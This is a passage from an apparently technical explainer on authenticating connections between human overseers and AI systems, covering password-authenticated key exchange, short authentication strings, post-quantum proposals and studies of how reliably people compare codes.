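Slowing guesses down is less disruptive than refusing them, but it protects a long-lived code poorly. At one try a minute, an attacker gets 525,600 tries in a year, enough to cover more than half of all six-digit codes. At one try an hour, her chance of guessing the code within a year is about 0.9%, but she can keep the overseer locked out by using each hourly try first. Separate limits for each network address do little against an attacker who can send from many addresses.

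A longer secret makes the limit on attempts unnecessary. Five random words from a list of 2,048 give 55 bits. An attacker who made a thousand tries every second for a year would succeed with probability below one in a million, so the endpoint would not have to lock out the overseer during an attack. She would have to type five words instead of six digits, which seems reasonable for a channel that carries emergency stops.

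If people will tolerate only a six-digit code, the overseer can use it once, at installation, to exchange long-term keys, as HomeKit does. An attacker can disrupt the pairing and force the operator to issue a new code, which gives the attacker another three chances in a million of guessing it. Once the pairing is complete, the endpoint accepts orders authenticated with the long-term keys and can turn off code entry.

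### When one end stores the password

CPace is a balanced PAKE, which means that both ends hold the same secret. A thief who copies it from the AI system's storage can pose as either side. This risk is small for a code that both ends have already used and erased, but serious if the overseer uses one long-lived passphrase for fifty AI systems, because a thief who broke into one could give orders to the other forty-nine.

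In an augmented PAKE, only the overseer's laptop uses the password. The endpoint stores a verifier derived from the password. The verifier lets the endpoint check the laptop's answers but does not let someone who steals it pose as the overseer. Abdalla and colleagues recommend augmented PAKEs wherever a server keeps passwords in permanent storage, and point to OPAQUE, which the Internet's standards bodies published as RFC 9807 in July 2025.

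OPAQUE begins with an exchange in which the endpoint helps process the password without seeing it. With the small numbers used above, suppose the password hashes to 3 and the endpoint keeps a secret number, 7, for this overseer.

1. The laptop disguises the 3 by raising it to a random power, 4, and sends the remainder, 12.
2. The endpoint raises 12 to its secret power and returns 16.
3. The laptop removes the disguise by raising 16 to the power 3, which undoes the 4 because 4 × 3 is one more than 11. It gets 2, the remainder of 3⁷.

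The laptop now has a number that depends on both the password and the endpoint's secret, though it has not learned the 7 and the endpoint has not learned the 3. The laptop derives a private key from this number. The endpoint has stored the matching public key since the overseer registered, so the two can run an ordinary authenticated key exchange, much like the one in the previous section.

A thief who copies the endpoint's storage gets the 7 and the public key. She can then guess passwords offline, which she could not do before the theft because testing a guess requires the 7. She will be able to find a six-digit code this way, even if the hash function is slow, but not a strong passphrase. With either kind of PAKE, she can also impersonate the endpoint, so the overseer still depends on the secrets stored there staying secure.

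### Where the standards stand

The specifications come from the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), which reviews cryptography for the Internet's standards bodies. CFRG (2025) opened a three-week final call for comments on CPace that ended on 1 December 2025. The draft, by Abdalla and colleagues, was in its twenty-first revision and in final review in June 2026, according to its public record, and a status list from CFRG's July meeting still showed it in final review. When it becomes an RFC, it will be an informational document rather than an Internet standard, but developers can implement it in the same way.

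The same group has begun to consider PAKEs that would resist attacks by quantum computers. A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, and the security of both CPace and OPAQUE depends on that problem being hard. The main post-quantum standard for key exchange, ML-KEM from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies instead on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

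*Hybrid Post-Quantum Password Authenticated Key Exchange* (Vos, Jarecki and Wood, 2026) proposes CPaceOQUAKE+. The draft dates from July 2026, and the group had not adopted it by then. The protocol runs CPace and then a second PAKE, OQUAKE, which uses Bellovin and Merritt's idea with an ML-KEM public key in place of the Diffie–Hellman value. ML-KEM public keys do not look like random bytes, so encrypting them directly under the password would again allow the partition attack. The software has to re-encode them first.

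The order of the two stages matters because OQUAKE hides the password only while the lattice problem is hard. If the two ran side by side on the same password, an attacker who broke the lattice problem could guess the password offline from the OQUAKE half, then use it to compromise the CPace half. In the design by Vos and colleagues, the key from CPace goes into OQUAKE together with the password, so the attacker would also have to guess a full-length random key. If the attacker breaks discrete logarithms instead, the CPace messages still fit every password equally well, as in the table of candidate bases, and nothing outside OQUAKE lets the attacker check a guess.

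| Protocol | Kind | Status in July 2026 | What has to stay hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPace | Balanced | Draft in final review | Discrete logarithms on a curve |
| OPAQUE | Augmented | RFC 9807 (July 2025) | Discrete logarithms on a curve |
| CPaceOQUAKE | Balanced | Proposal | Either discrete logarithms or lattices |
| CPaceOQUAKE+ | Augmented | Proposal | Either discrete logarithms or lattices |

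The extra safety makes the exchange slower, because CPace takes two messages, CPaceOQUAKE four and CPaceOQUAKE+ five. Vos and colleagues concede that the hybrid is new and has had little peer review, although at least three groups have independently analysed the underlying design.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Until the end of 2026, these proposals seemed to be preparation for a quantum computer that was still far off. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards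 by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems on 2 December to speed up the same change, and engineers have been trying to infer from the advisory's wording which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to list any systems that use curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and it accepts P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already required P-384 or long RSA keys, so it could have named the same algorithms without any new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a broader warning from Matthew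 Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem extends to anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

CPace would be directly exposed if Valsorda is right, because its first two recommended suites use the 256-bit curves he names, P-256 and Curve25519. It also recommends suites that use P-384, P-521 and Curve448, so developers can move to a larger curve without changing the protocol. However, a larger curve may only delay a break if Prince's wider warning is accurate.

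A break would do more harm to a password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) than to an ordinary key exchange. An attacker who records an ordinary exchange and later breaks it can read that session. If she breaks a recorded PAKE run, she can also test passwords against it offline, as Vos and colleagues explain, and use the right one to pose as the overseer until the overseer changes it. Sending the PAKE through a post-quantum encrypted tunnel hides it from passive listeners. But if nothing else authenticates the tunnel, an attacker can pose as the other endpoint, take part in one run, and then try to break that run.

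CPace slows the attacker down by including the session identifier in the base. Every candidate code in every session then has a different base, so she must solve a new discrete logarithm for each guess. Its designers call the protocol "quantum-annoying". On average she would need about half a million solutions to find a six-digit code. If each took an hour, that would take 57 years on one machine; at a second each, it would take about six days. Without the session identifier and the names in the base, she could solve the problem once for each of the million codes and reuse the answers against everyone. Some other PAKEs offer less protection. SPAKE2+ relies on constants that all its users share, and Vos and colleagues note that a single discrete logarithm would expose every server that uses the same curve to offline guessing.

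The danger therefore depends on how long the secret stays in use. Vos and colleagues consider one-time device pairing a comparatively weak reason to adopt a post-quantum PAKE, because a stolen code is of little use if nobody will use it again. If an overseer pairs with an AI system using a random code that expires after five minutes, an attack that takes a week to recover the code comes too late. She would still want ML-KEM in the key exchange for later sessions, so that nobody can decrypt recordings of them. An overseer who types the same passphrase every morning is at much greater risk, and would benefit from changing it once her software has moved to post-quantum algorithms.

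In November Anthropic circulated a quantum attack on the family of lattices behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found that against the current standards the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The joint statement describes the December weaknesses as unrelated. CIRG expects the attack to improve and encourages designers to combine schemes based on different mathematics, as CPaceOQUAKE+ does.

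Pairing software also has to choose which type of long-term keys to exchange. HomeKit uses Curve25519 keys. If attackers learn to forge signatures on that curve, they can pose as a paired device without guessing its code, even if the PAKE at installation was perfect. ML-DSA, another NIST standard, is the post-quantum replacement for signatures. Its smallest public key is 1,312 bytes, or more than 10,000 bits. No person could compare a key that long by eye, but a six-digit code can protect its exchange as well as it protects the exchange of a 256-bit key.

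## Checking a connection by comparing a short code

If an overseer connecting to an AI system for the first time shares no secret with it, she can't use a password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE). She can instead check that both ends computed the same short authentication string (SAS), a code derived from their key exchange. But an attacker in the middle may be able to make the codes match even though the two ends hold different keys.

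### A short hash that the attacker can match

In the simplest design, the laptop and the endpoint run a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and each displays a six-digit hash (about 20 bits) of the two public values. If nobody interferes, both hash the same values and show the same code. If an attacker has replaced the values, each end hashes its own value and one from the attacker, and two unrelated six-digit codes match only one time in a million.

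The attacker does not have to rely on luck, though:

1. She holds back the laptop's public value, sends the endpoint one of her own, and receives the endpoint's value in reply. She can now compute the code that the endpoint will display, say 482913.
2. She generates a new key pair and hashes its public value together with the laptop's. If the result is not 482913, she tries another key pair.
3. When a key pair gives 482913, she sends its public value to the laptop.

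As with a fingerprint cut to 20 bits, the attacker needs to try about a million key pairs to find a match. The overseer then sees two identical codes and shares a key with the attacker. If both ends send their values without waiting for each other, the search is even shorter. Zimmermann (2011) explains in *ZRTP*, the specification of a protocol for encrypted telephone calls, that the attacker can then vary the values she sends to both sides. A thousand candidates for each side give a million combinations, and one of them will probably produce matching codes.

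A better hash function would not help. Pasini (2005), in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels*, examined every protocol in which one end only sends and the other only receives. An attacker who can delay the code succeeds with probability of about

1 − e^(−TQ/s)

where s is the number of possible codes, T is the number of runs she simulates on her own machines, and Q is the number of genuine codes she has collected. With a million possible codes, one genuine code and a million simulated runs, she succeeds 63% of the time. To keep the code short, the receiving end has to contribute something that she cannot predict.

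### Committing before the other side answers

In Vaudenay's protocol, the receiving end contributes a random string. Suppose the AI system's endpoint has to send its public key to the overseer's laptop. This example uses 8-bit strings, though real software would use about 20 bits and display them as decimal digits.

1. The endpoint picks a random string R_A, 10110010. It sends its public key along with a commitment to the key and R_A together.
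2. The laptop picks its own random string R_B, 01101001, and sends it openly.
3. The endpoint opens the commitment. The laptop checks that the opening fits the public key from step 1, and learns R_A.
4. Both ends compute R_A ⊕ R_B. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) means comparing the strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ, which gives 11011011. Somebody carries the endpoint's result to the overseer over the second channel, and the laptop accepts the key if the result equals its own.

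The commitment has to cover the public key as well as R_A. If it covered only R_A, the attacker could replace the key in step 1 and forward everything else unchanged. Both ends would then compute the same code every time, and the laptop would accept the attacker's key.

To attack the full protocol, she has to exchange messages with both the laptop and the endpoint. She sends the laptop her own key and a commitment to a string R_A′, and she sends the endpoint a string R_B′ in place of the laptop's R_B. The codes match if R_A ⊕ R_B′ = R_A′ ⊕ R_B. She can interleave the two conversations in any order, but there are only two cases.

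If the attacker answers the endpoint before committing to the laptop, the endpoint opens its commitment, and she learns R_A and the code the endpoint will display. She must then commit to R_A′ before the laptop picks R_B at random. Exactly one of the 2ᵏ strings the laptop could pick makes the codes match. She cannot change R_A′ after seeing R_B, because a commitment opens to only one value, so her chance of getting matching codes is 2⁻ᵏ.

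If the attacker commits to the laptop before answering the endpoint, the laptop replies with R_B, and she then knows the code it will compute. Only one answer to the endpoint, R_A ⊕ R_A′ ⊕ R_B, produces the same code there. To work out that answer she needs R_A, which the endpoint reveals only after receiving her answer. She therefore has to guess, and her chance of success is again 2⁻ᵏ, plus any advantage she gains by attacking the commitment.

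Vaudenay proves that an attacker's single attempt against a k-bit code succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ + ε, where ε measures how well she can cheat the commitment scheme in the computing time she has. In one of his examples, the endpoint hashes the key, R_A and 80 further random bits into a 160-bit commitment. By his formulas, computing 2⁴⁰ hashes, about a trillion, would raise her chance of success against a 20-bit code by only about 2⁻⁶⁰. The proof requires a somewhat stronger commitment scheme than the usual definition provides, because otherwise she might turn the endpoint's commitment into a related one of her own without knowing what was inside.

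No protocol with a code of the same length can reduce an attacker's chance of success below 1/s, where s is the number of possible codes. In Pasini's general attack, the attacker runs the protocol honestly with each end, using different keys, and succeeds if the two codes match. This happens with probability 1/s if all codes are equally likely, and more often if some codes are more common than others. Developers who leave out awkward codes should count how many remain, because having fewer codes also makes the attack more likely to succeed.

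### What the second channel has to guarantee

The proof assumes only that the second channel is authentic, so the attacker may still read, delay or replay a code. Pasini compared everyday channels by what they guarantee:

| | Face to face | Telephone | Letter | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can forge or alter a message | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody can overhear | Yes | No | No | No |
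| The message is sure to arrive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The message arrives at once | Yes | No | No | No |

Vaudenay's protocol needs only the first row, so even a postcard would work. The entries for telephone and letter assume that the recipient recognises the voice or the handwriting. Voice cloning has made that assumption less safe for the telephone. A chat window or web dashboard belongs in the email column if it reaches the overseer over the network she is trying to check.

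Christian Gehrmann, Chris Mitchell and Kaisa Nyberg published MANA I, an earlier protocol for pairing wireless devices, in 2004. The sender transmits its public key over the network, picks a short random string K, and computes a short hash of the key that depends on K. It sends K and the hash over the second channel, and the receiver recomputes the hash to check the key. The attacker cannot prepare another key with a matching hash in advance because she does not know K.

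Vaudenay's attack uses the delay that his own protocol tolerates:

1. The attacker stops the public key on the network and the code on the second channel, and reads both.
2. Now that she knows K, she searches for a key of her own that gives the same short hash.
3. She delivers her key to the laptop.
4. She lets the genuine code through.

Nobody has forged anything on the second channel, and the laptop's check succeeds. Pasini proves MANA I secure when the attacker cannot delay the code, because she must then choose her key before learning K. That condition holds when a user stands next to both devices and copies the code across immediately, but not when an overseer gets the code by voicemail or in a support ticket, even with the same software. Vaudenay notes that MANA I is also safe if the sender can check that the receiver is already listening, as in a live telephone call.

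### How long the code has to be

The figure of 2⁻ᵏ applies to one run at each end. If the sending side takes part in Q_A runs and the receiving side in Q_B, the attacker's chance rises to about

Q_A × Q_B × 2⁻ᵏ

The bound includes the product Q_A × Q_B because the second channel shows which party sent a code but not which run the code belongs to, so an attacker can try to match any run at one end with any run at the other. To prove the bound, Vaudenay picks one such pair at random before the attack begins. The probability that the attack succeeds on that pair is at least its overall success probability divided by Q_A × Q_B, and at most 2⁻ᵏ + ε.

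Real attacks come close to this limit. The attacker can hold back one genuine code and start runs with the laptop until that code fits one of them, but the laptop then records a great many failed runs. It records fewer if she instead collects genuine codes from the endpoint until she has nearly all of them. She then needs only one run with the laptop, and delivers whichever stored code fits. She can also divide the runs between the two ends, and about a thousand at each give her a good chance against a 20-bit code.

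Vaudenay calculated code lengths for a network of about a million machines (2²⁰), each running the protocol about a thousand times (2¹⁰), and accepted a risk of 1 in 1,024. For two parties, he accepted the same risk as a cash machine that allows three tries at a four-digit PIN.

| What the code protects | Run pairs | Accepted risk | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties with three tries each | 9 | 3 in 10,000 | 15 |
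| One chosen machine in the network | 2⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,024 | 50 |
| Every machine in the network | 2⁵⁸ | 1 in 1,024 | 68 |

A 15-bit code can be written as five digits, and a 50-bit code as five short English words. The number of bits needed is log₂(number of pairs / accepted risk), so lowering the accepted risk from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in a million adds ten bits.

An AI service could start far more sessions than a person's laptop does. Suppose a company runs one for a million overseers, and each overseer connects to about three new AI sessions a day, each with a new key. That makes about 2¹⁰ runs a year for each overseer and 2³⁰, or a billion, for the company. Suppose also that the attacker can interfere with all of them, and that the company accepts a risk of one in a million over the year. The length then depends heavily on what the second channel states alongside each code:

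| Stated with the code | Run pairs for one overseer | Bits to protect one overseer | Bits to protect all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's name | 2⁴⁰ | 60 (18 digits) | 80 (24 digits) |
| The company's and the overseer's names | 2²⁰ | 40 (12 digits) | 60 (18 digits) |
| Both names and the date | about 2¹² | 32 (10 digits) | 52 (16 digits) |

If the code comes with only the company's name, a code that the service produced for one customer can be used to attack any other customer. Every overseer then has to compare one more digit if ten times as many copies of the AI system are started under that name. Adding the overseer's name and the date, which people can check easily, shortens the code by eight digits.

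The service has to enforce the limits behind these figures. The last row assumes that neither end accepts more than three runs a day in one overseer's name. An attacker could use up those three runs each morning and lock the overseer out, as described in the previous section.

An overseer can avoid most of this by using the code once to exchange long-term keys. If each end makes three tries in the whole year and her name is stated with the code, there are nine pairs of tries, and a seven-digit code keeps the risk to her below one in a million. Vaudenay also assumes this use, and calls the protocol unnecessary once a public key is in place.

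### One code for both directions

So far, the check has confirmed only whose key the laptop received. The key the endpoint received must be confirmed too. The laptop cannot do this by sending "the codes matched" over the new connection, because an attacker in the middle could send the endpoint the same message. A trusted person has to confirm the match at the endpoint. For example, a technician in the data centre could listen to the overseer read out her code, compare it with the one on the server's console, and press a button if they match.

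Vaudenay's version for both directions has each side commit to a random string, which takes four messages. In 2006 Pasini and Vaudenay, in *SAS-Based Authenticated Key Agreement*, reduced this to three:

1. The laptop sends its public key and a commitment to that key and a long random string K.
2. The endpoint sends its own public key and a short random string R.
3. The laptop opens the commitment. Both ends compute the code, which is R ⊕ h, where h is a short hash of the endpoint's public key that depends on K.

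If the attacker replaces the endpoint's key, she must do so before the laptop reveals K, so she cannot tell how the replacement will change the code. If she replaces the laptop's key, she must commit to her own K before she sees R. When the public keys are Diffie–Hellman values, these three messages also complete the key exchange. Over Q runs, the attacker's chance of success is at most about Q(Q − 1)/2 × 2⁻ᵏ, or 2⁻ᵏ for each pair of runs, and a simple attack nearly reaches that limit. Pasini and Vaudenay consider 20 bits enough for a small community of human users.

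This idea was in use before its security was proved. According to Pasini and Vaudenay, PGPfone, a program for encrypted calls, worked in a similar way in 1995. The caller's software committed to its public value, received the other side's, opened the commitment, and displayed part of a hash of both values. ZRTP follows the same order. With a 16-bit code, an attacker on the line has a 1 in 65,536 chance of going unnoticed when the two people read their codes aloud.

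ZRTP also makes a late check useful. Each end stores a secret from every call and mixes it into the key for the next. An attacker must therefore intercept the first call and every call after it, because if she misses one, she cannot intercept later ones. If two people first compare codes in their tenth call and the codes match, they know that nobody intercepted the previous nine, as long as the chain of stored secrets is unbroken. An overseer could confirm old reports this way, but the check would come too late to stop an order forged in the second call.

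Zimmermann warns that letting a robot voice at the far end read out the code is "worse than useless", because an attacker can easily produce the same voice. This also applies to an AI system that speaks its own code over the connection, however familiar it sounds. The specification allows software to sign the code when no people are available, but the other end must already know the signing key, or at least have stored it during an earlier connection that nobody attacked.

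### Bluetooth, and a public code that became a secret

Many people have used an SAS without knowing it, by pairing Bluetooth devices through numeric comparison. Both devices need a display and a way to answer yes or no. They exchange public keys, and one commits to a random number. The other sends its own random number, and the first then reveals the number it committed to. Each device computes six digits from the two keys and the two numbers, and the user presses "yes" on both if the digits match. Lindell (2009), in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, proved that this method, as specified in Bluetooth 2.1, is secure under stated assumptions about the cryptographic functions.

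Bluetooth has another method, passkey entry, which also uses six digits. One device displays a random passkey, the user types it into the other, and the devices prove to each other that they both know it. Here the digits have to stay secret until the pairing is over. von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues (2021), in *Method Confusion Attack on Bluetooth Pairing*, found that an attacker can run a different method with each device. Suppose the user wants to pair a watch with a phone:

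1. The attacker poses as the phone and runs numeric comparison with the watch. The watch displays 482913, and the attacker can compute this number too.
2. She poses as the watch and runs passkey entry with the phone, which asks for a passkey.
3. The user reads 482913 off the watch, types it into the phone, and confirms on the watch.
4. The attacker knows the passkey, so she completes the pairing with the phone as well.

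The attacker is now in the middle of a connection that both devices treat as secure. In a study with 40 participants, nobody noticed the attack and 37 completed the pairing. In its statement *Bluetooth Security*, the Bluetooth SIG, the industry group behind the standard, describes the same mistake and concedes that some products may not clearly distinguish the two kinds of number.

Lindell's proof still holds, but it covers only numeric comparison. Fischlin and Sanina (2021) point out that earlier analyses often treated the methods one at a time, and that attacks like this one rule out a proof that the whole suite is a secure authenticated key exchange. The same kind of attack could work against a pairing tool for AI systems that offered both a PAKE and an SAS with six-digit codes. Making the two kinds of code look different would help. If the PAKE accepted only words and the SAS displayed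 only digits, an overseer could not type the SAS code into the PAKE field.

### Building the check into messaging apps

The overseer's problem also arises on a large scale in messaging apps. The provider's server hands out everyone's public keys, and whoever controls it can hand out false ones. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes an optional check in which two users compare short codes using Vaudenay's protocol. Each phone then stores a hash of the other user's long-term account key. That key signs the keys of all the user's devices, so the two users do not have to compare codes again when one of them adds a phone or laptop.

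The operator of an AI system could arrange its keys in the same way. One long-term key, which the overseer checks once, would sign the key of each new or rebuilt server. The overseer would not see a warning at every rebuild, and the operator would not have to copy one private key to every machine. An attacker would gain the most from stealing the long-term key, so the operator should keep it off the servers that run the model.

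Signal and WhatsApp start conversations with a key exchange called X3DH, which is secure only if the provider's server hands out the right keys. In *Security without Trusted Third Parties*, Gu, Jarecki and colleagues (2025) add a short authentication string (SAS) to X3DH, using one extra message flow. Their protocol uses a verifiable random function, which turns any input into a random-looking output that only the holder of a private key can compute and prove correct. The public key serves as a commitment because it fixes every future output without revealing any of them. Unlike an ordinary commitment, it can be reused for many runs. These public keys have the same form as Diffie–Hellman keys, so the apps can use those X3DH already sends. If the two users compare their codes and they match, the connection is secure even when an attacker controls the server.

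The designers of X3DH wanted conversations to be deniable, meaning that a record of the exchange cannot prove to an outsider that two people set up a connection. Jarecki, Nazarian and Rai (2026), in *X3DH with Deniable Authentication without Trusted Third Parties*, explain that the extra proof in the 2025 protocol removes this property because it comes from a verifiable random function, which is in effect a signature. Their replacement produces proofs that only the intended recipient can check. It almost restores deniability and fits into X3DH just as easily.

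A journalist's source may need deniability, but an organisation that oversees AI systems will more often want a record that lets an auditor establish later who connected to which system. The 2025 protocol may suit that purpose better, although a record of the connection does not show what orders anyone gave over it.

### Choosing between a PAKE and an SAS

| | PAKE | SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before the connection | The same secret at both ends | Nothing |
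| Needed during the connection | Nothing from the second channel | A code that nobody can forge |
| Who can try a guess | Anyone who can reach the endpoint | Only someone who interferes while people are comparing codes |
| If the code leaks | The attacker can pose as either end while it is valid | No harm |
| If the person is careless | A mistyped code stops the connection | A careless "yes" lets the attacker in |

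With an SAS, the endpoint stores no password that an attacker could steal. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 therefore also do less harm, because an attacker who breaks a recorded run can read that session but gains nothing she can reuse. The check can rely on hash functions alone, so developers can switch to a post-quantum key exchange without changing the short code or how people compare it. They do not need a special construction such as CPaceOQUAKE+.

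The main weakness of an SAS is that it relies on a person. In a PAKE, the software detects a wrong code and refuses the connection, but with an SAS, a hurried overseer can press "yes" without looking, and the software cannot detect this. Pasini's version for OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, prevents this by making the user type the code she hears over the telephone before she can connect.

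Pasini also describes the case where this works best. A bank's server has failed and come back with new keys while its administrator is abroad. The administrator phones a responsible person at the bank, who reads him the code, and he types it in. An overseer who urgently needs to reach a rebuilt AI system is in much the same position, provided that someone she trusts is at the machine.

The drawback is that this person has to be available for every new connection. Pasini expects calls asking for codes to quickly overload an administrator with many hosts, whereas one published fingerprint can serve any number of users. For an AI system that runs unattended, a PAKE is often more practical, because the operator can deliver a random code in advance and nobody has to be available when the connection is made.

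## How well people compare codes and recognise voices

The proofs for short authentication strings (SAS) assume that a person shown two different codes will notice the difference and refuse the connection. But people may compare the codes and miss the difference, or press "yes" without looking. Researchers know much more about the first kind of failure, because people who volunteer for an experiment on comparing codes usually do compare them.

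### Looking and missing the difference

In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (2016), Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues tested 1,047 people online. Participants saw a business card next to a phone and judged whether the codes on the two matched. Each code stood for a 112-bit fingerprint. Of the 40 scored comparisons, 36 showed identical codes. The other four simulated an attacker who had found a key whose fingerprint matched the real one in 80 of the 112 bits, including the beginning and the end, where people look most carefully.

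| How the code was written | Attacks missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 10.4% | 11.2 s |
| PGP word list | 8.8% | 13.0 s |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 8.5% | 10.2 s |
| Decimal digits | 6.3% | 10.6 s |
| Larger word list | 5.7% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 s |

The sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer." They did better than every other format, though their lead over the larger word list could be due to chance. In a pilot, people who met attacks more often caught a larger share of them. Real attacks are rare, so an overseer will probably do worse than the participants did.

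Pictures are quicker to compare than text but less predictable. Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) tested eight ways of showing a key fingerprint with 661 participants in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* A simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best design and 72% with the worst.

People also miss more attacks when codes are longer. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) describes an experiment in which 162 people compared codes of 20, 40 or 60 digits, in the format that Signal and WhatsApp use. In the simulated attacks, only one block of five digits differed, just past the middle. People missed 13% of these attacks with 20 digits, 31% with 40 and 44% with 60. Of the 54 people who compared 60-digit codes, 17 missed all four attacks. At all three lengths, people wrongly rejected identical codes only 1% to 3%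 of the time.

However, the three lengths faced attackers of different strengths. Finding a key whose code matches the 20-digit code in every block but one takes about 2²⁹ hash computations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. For the 60-digit code, it takes about 2⁹⁵, far more than any ordinary attacker could perform.

### Comparing at a distance

These online experiments showed both codes on one screen, but an overseer whose AI system is in a distant data centre has to get the second code from somebody else. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, tested how much this matters with 25 university students. The students knew about the attack, had been told to be careful, and had no other task. When they sat beside the experimenter and could see both phones, they accepted only 1% to 3% of mismatched codes.

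In other trials the experimenter sat in another room and either read the code out over an internet call or sent it as a text message:

| | One character differs | One block differs | Everything differs | Matching codes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 digits, read aloud | 37% accepted | 29% accepted | 13% accepted | 0% |
| 60 digits, sent as text | 60% accepted | 52% accepted | 7% accepted | 23% |

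With the text message, students had to remember digits while switching between two apps on one phone, which some called frustrating. An overseer who reads a code off her laptop while listening to a telephone avoids the switching. Still, students missed a quarter of the attacks overall when the codes were spoken. The differences between the remote methods could be chance in such a small group, but the difference between remote and side-by-side comparison was statistically significant.

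The column of wholly different codes is the most relevant for an SAS, because the commitment stops an attacker from searching for a near match. The chance that her code differs from a six-digit code in exactly one digit is about 1 in 18,500.

Few researchers set out to measure how often people accept two wholly different codes as a match. But experimenters include such pairs to catch participants who click at random, and discard anyone who accepts one, so the number discarded gives some evidence. Dechand and colleagues discarded 46 of their 1,047 participants, who had each seen two such pairs, so people wrongly accepted between 2% and 4% of the pairs, depending on how many erred twice. The experiment on length discarded 22 of 184 participants, who had each seen four such pairs, so the rate was between 3% and 12%.

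Leaving these people out made sense for a study of near matches, but for an SAS their mistakes are the main result. Some of them were probably rushing to collect their payment, and an overseer has more at stake. However, the students in the remote experiment were trying hard and still accepted some wholly different codes. Each student saw only one such code per method, so the 7% and 13% figures are each based on two or three mistakes.

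Evidence on codes as short as an SAS is thinner. Kainda, Flechais and Roscoe (2009), in *Usability and Security of Out-Of-Band Channels in Secure Device Pairing Protocols*, had 30 people pair two phones to make a payment. When the code was a six-digit number, nobody accepted a mismatch, and a comparison took about six seconds. When the code mixed letters and digits, 13% accepted a mismatch. With only 30 people, the absence of errors on numeric codes would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

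### When more digits stop helping

The miss rate can be combined with the SAS bound from the previous section. Suppose a person accepts mismatched codes with probability m, and the code has k bits. An attack succeeds if the codes happen to match, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. It also succeeds if they differ and the person accepts them anyway, which has probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) × m. The sum is

m + (1 − m) × 2⁻ᵏ

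The table gives the result for decimal codes:

| Miss rate m | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.11% | 0.1001% |
| 3% | 3.97% | 3.01% | 3.0001% |
| 12% | 12.88% | 12.01% | 12.0001% |

Lengthening a code from four digits to six makes an attack a hundred times less likely to succeed if the person comparing codes catches every mismatch, but it makes almost no difference if they miss 3% of mismatches. Extra digits stop helping once the chance of an accidental match, 2⁻ᵏ, is well below the miss rate, m. At a miss rate of 3%, this happens after about two digits.

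Two digits would still be a poor choice, because a designer doesn't know who will use the code, and a careful overseer gets the full benefit of six digits. But the longer codes calculated earlier, such as 18 or 24 digits for a service with a billion sessions a year, cannot achieve the intended risk of one in a million unless people miss fewer than one mismatch in a million. Longer codes may even increase m.

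A miss rate of 3% is less alarming if the attacker wants to stay hidden. If she attacked 1,000 overseers, she would fool about 30, but the other 970 would see two codes that did not match and so have evidence of an attack. That evidence is useful only if they report it and somebody takes the reports seriously. In the remote experiment with text messages, students rejected 23% of codes that did match. An organisation with that many false alarms would soon treat a mismatch as a nuisance and tell people to try again.

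### Pressing "yes" without looking

If an overseer skips the check with probability q and misses 3% of mismatches when she does look, her overall miss rate is m = q + (1 − q) × 0.03. If she skips one check in five, m is 22%, nearly all of it from skipping.

The few figures on skipping suggest that q is often high. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* cites a 2011 inquiry by Peter Gutmann into whether SSH users check server fingerprints. He asked two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users, and staff could not recall or find a record of a single user who had checked a fingerprint through another channel. In a study by Dechand and colleagues, another 931 people started the task and gave up, most of them after the first few comparisons. This hints at reluctance, but Dechand and colleagues point out that their study does not show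 whether people are willing to compare fingerprints in practice.

Some people try to check a key but can't work out how. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) reports that Schröder and colleagues asked 28 computer science students to verify a contact's key in Signal, and 21 failed. Later studies found that clearer wording and a redesigned screen help. An organisation can also train its overseers, so this problem is easier to fix than indifference to checking.

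Others check only part of the code, which can be almost as bad as checking nothing. Signal and WhatsApp show 60 digits, 30 for each person's key. Vazquez Sandoval, Atashpendar and Lenzini (2020) point out in *Authentication and Key Management Automation in Decentralized Secure Email and Messaging* that a user who compares only one half may be checking her own key. They also examined p≡p, an email encryption program that shows users five words out of a possible ten to make the check less tedious. They estimate that an attacker needs about 2³⁸ tries to find a key that fools a user who checks four of the five words, and about 2³² for a user who checks three.

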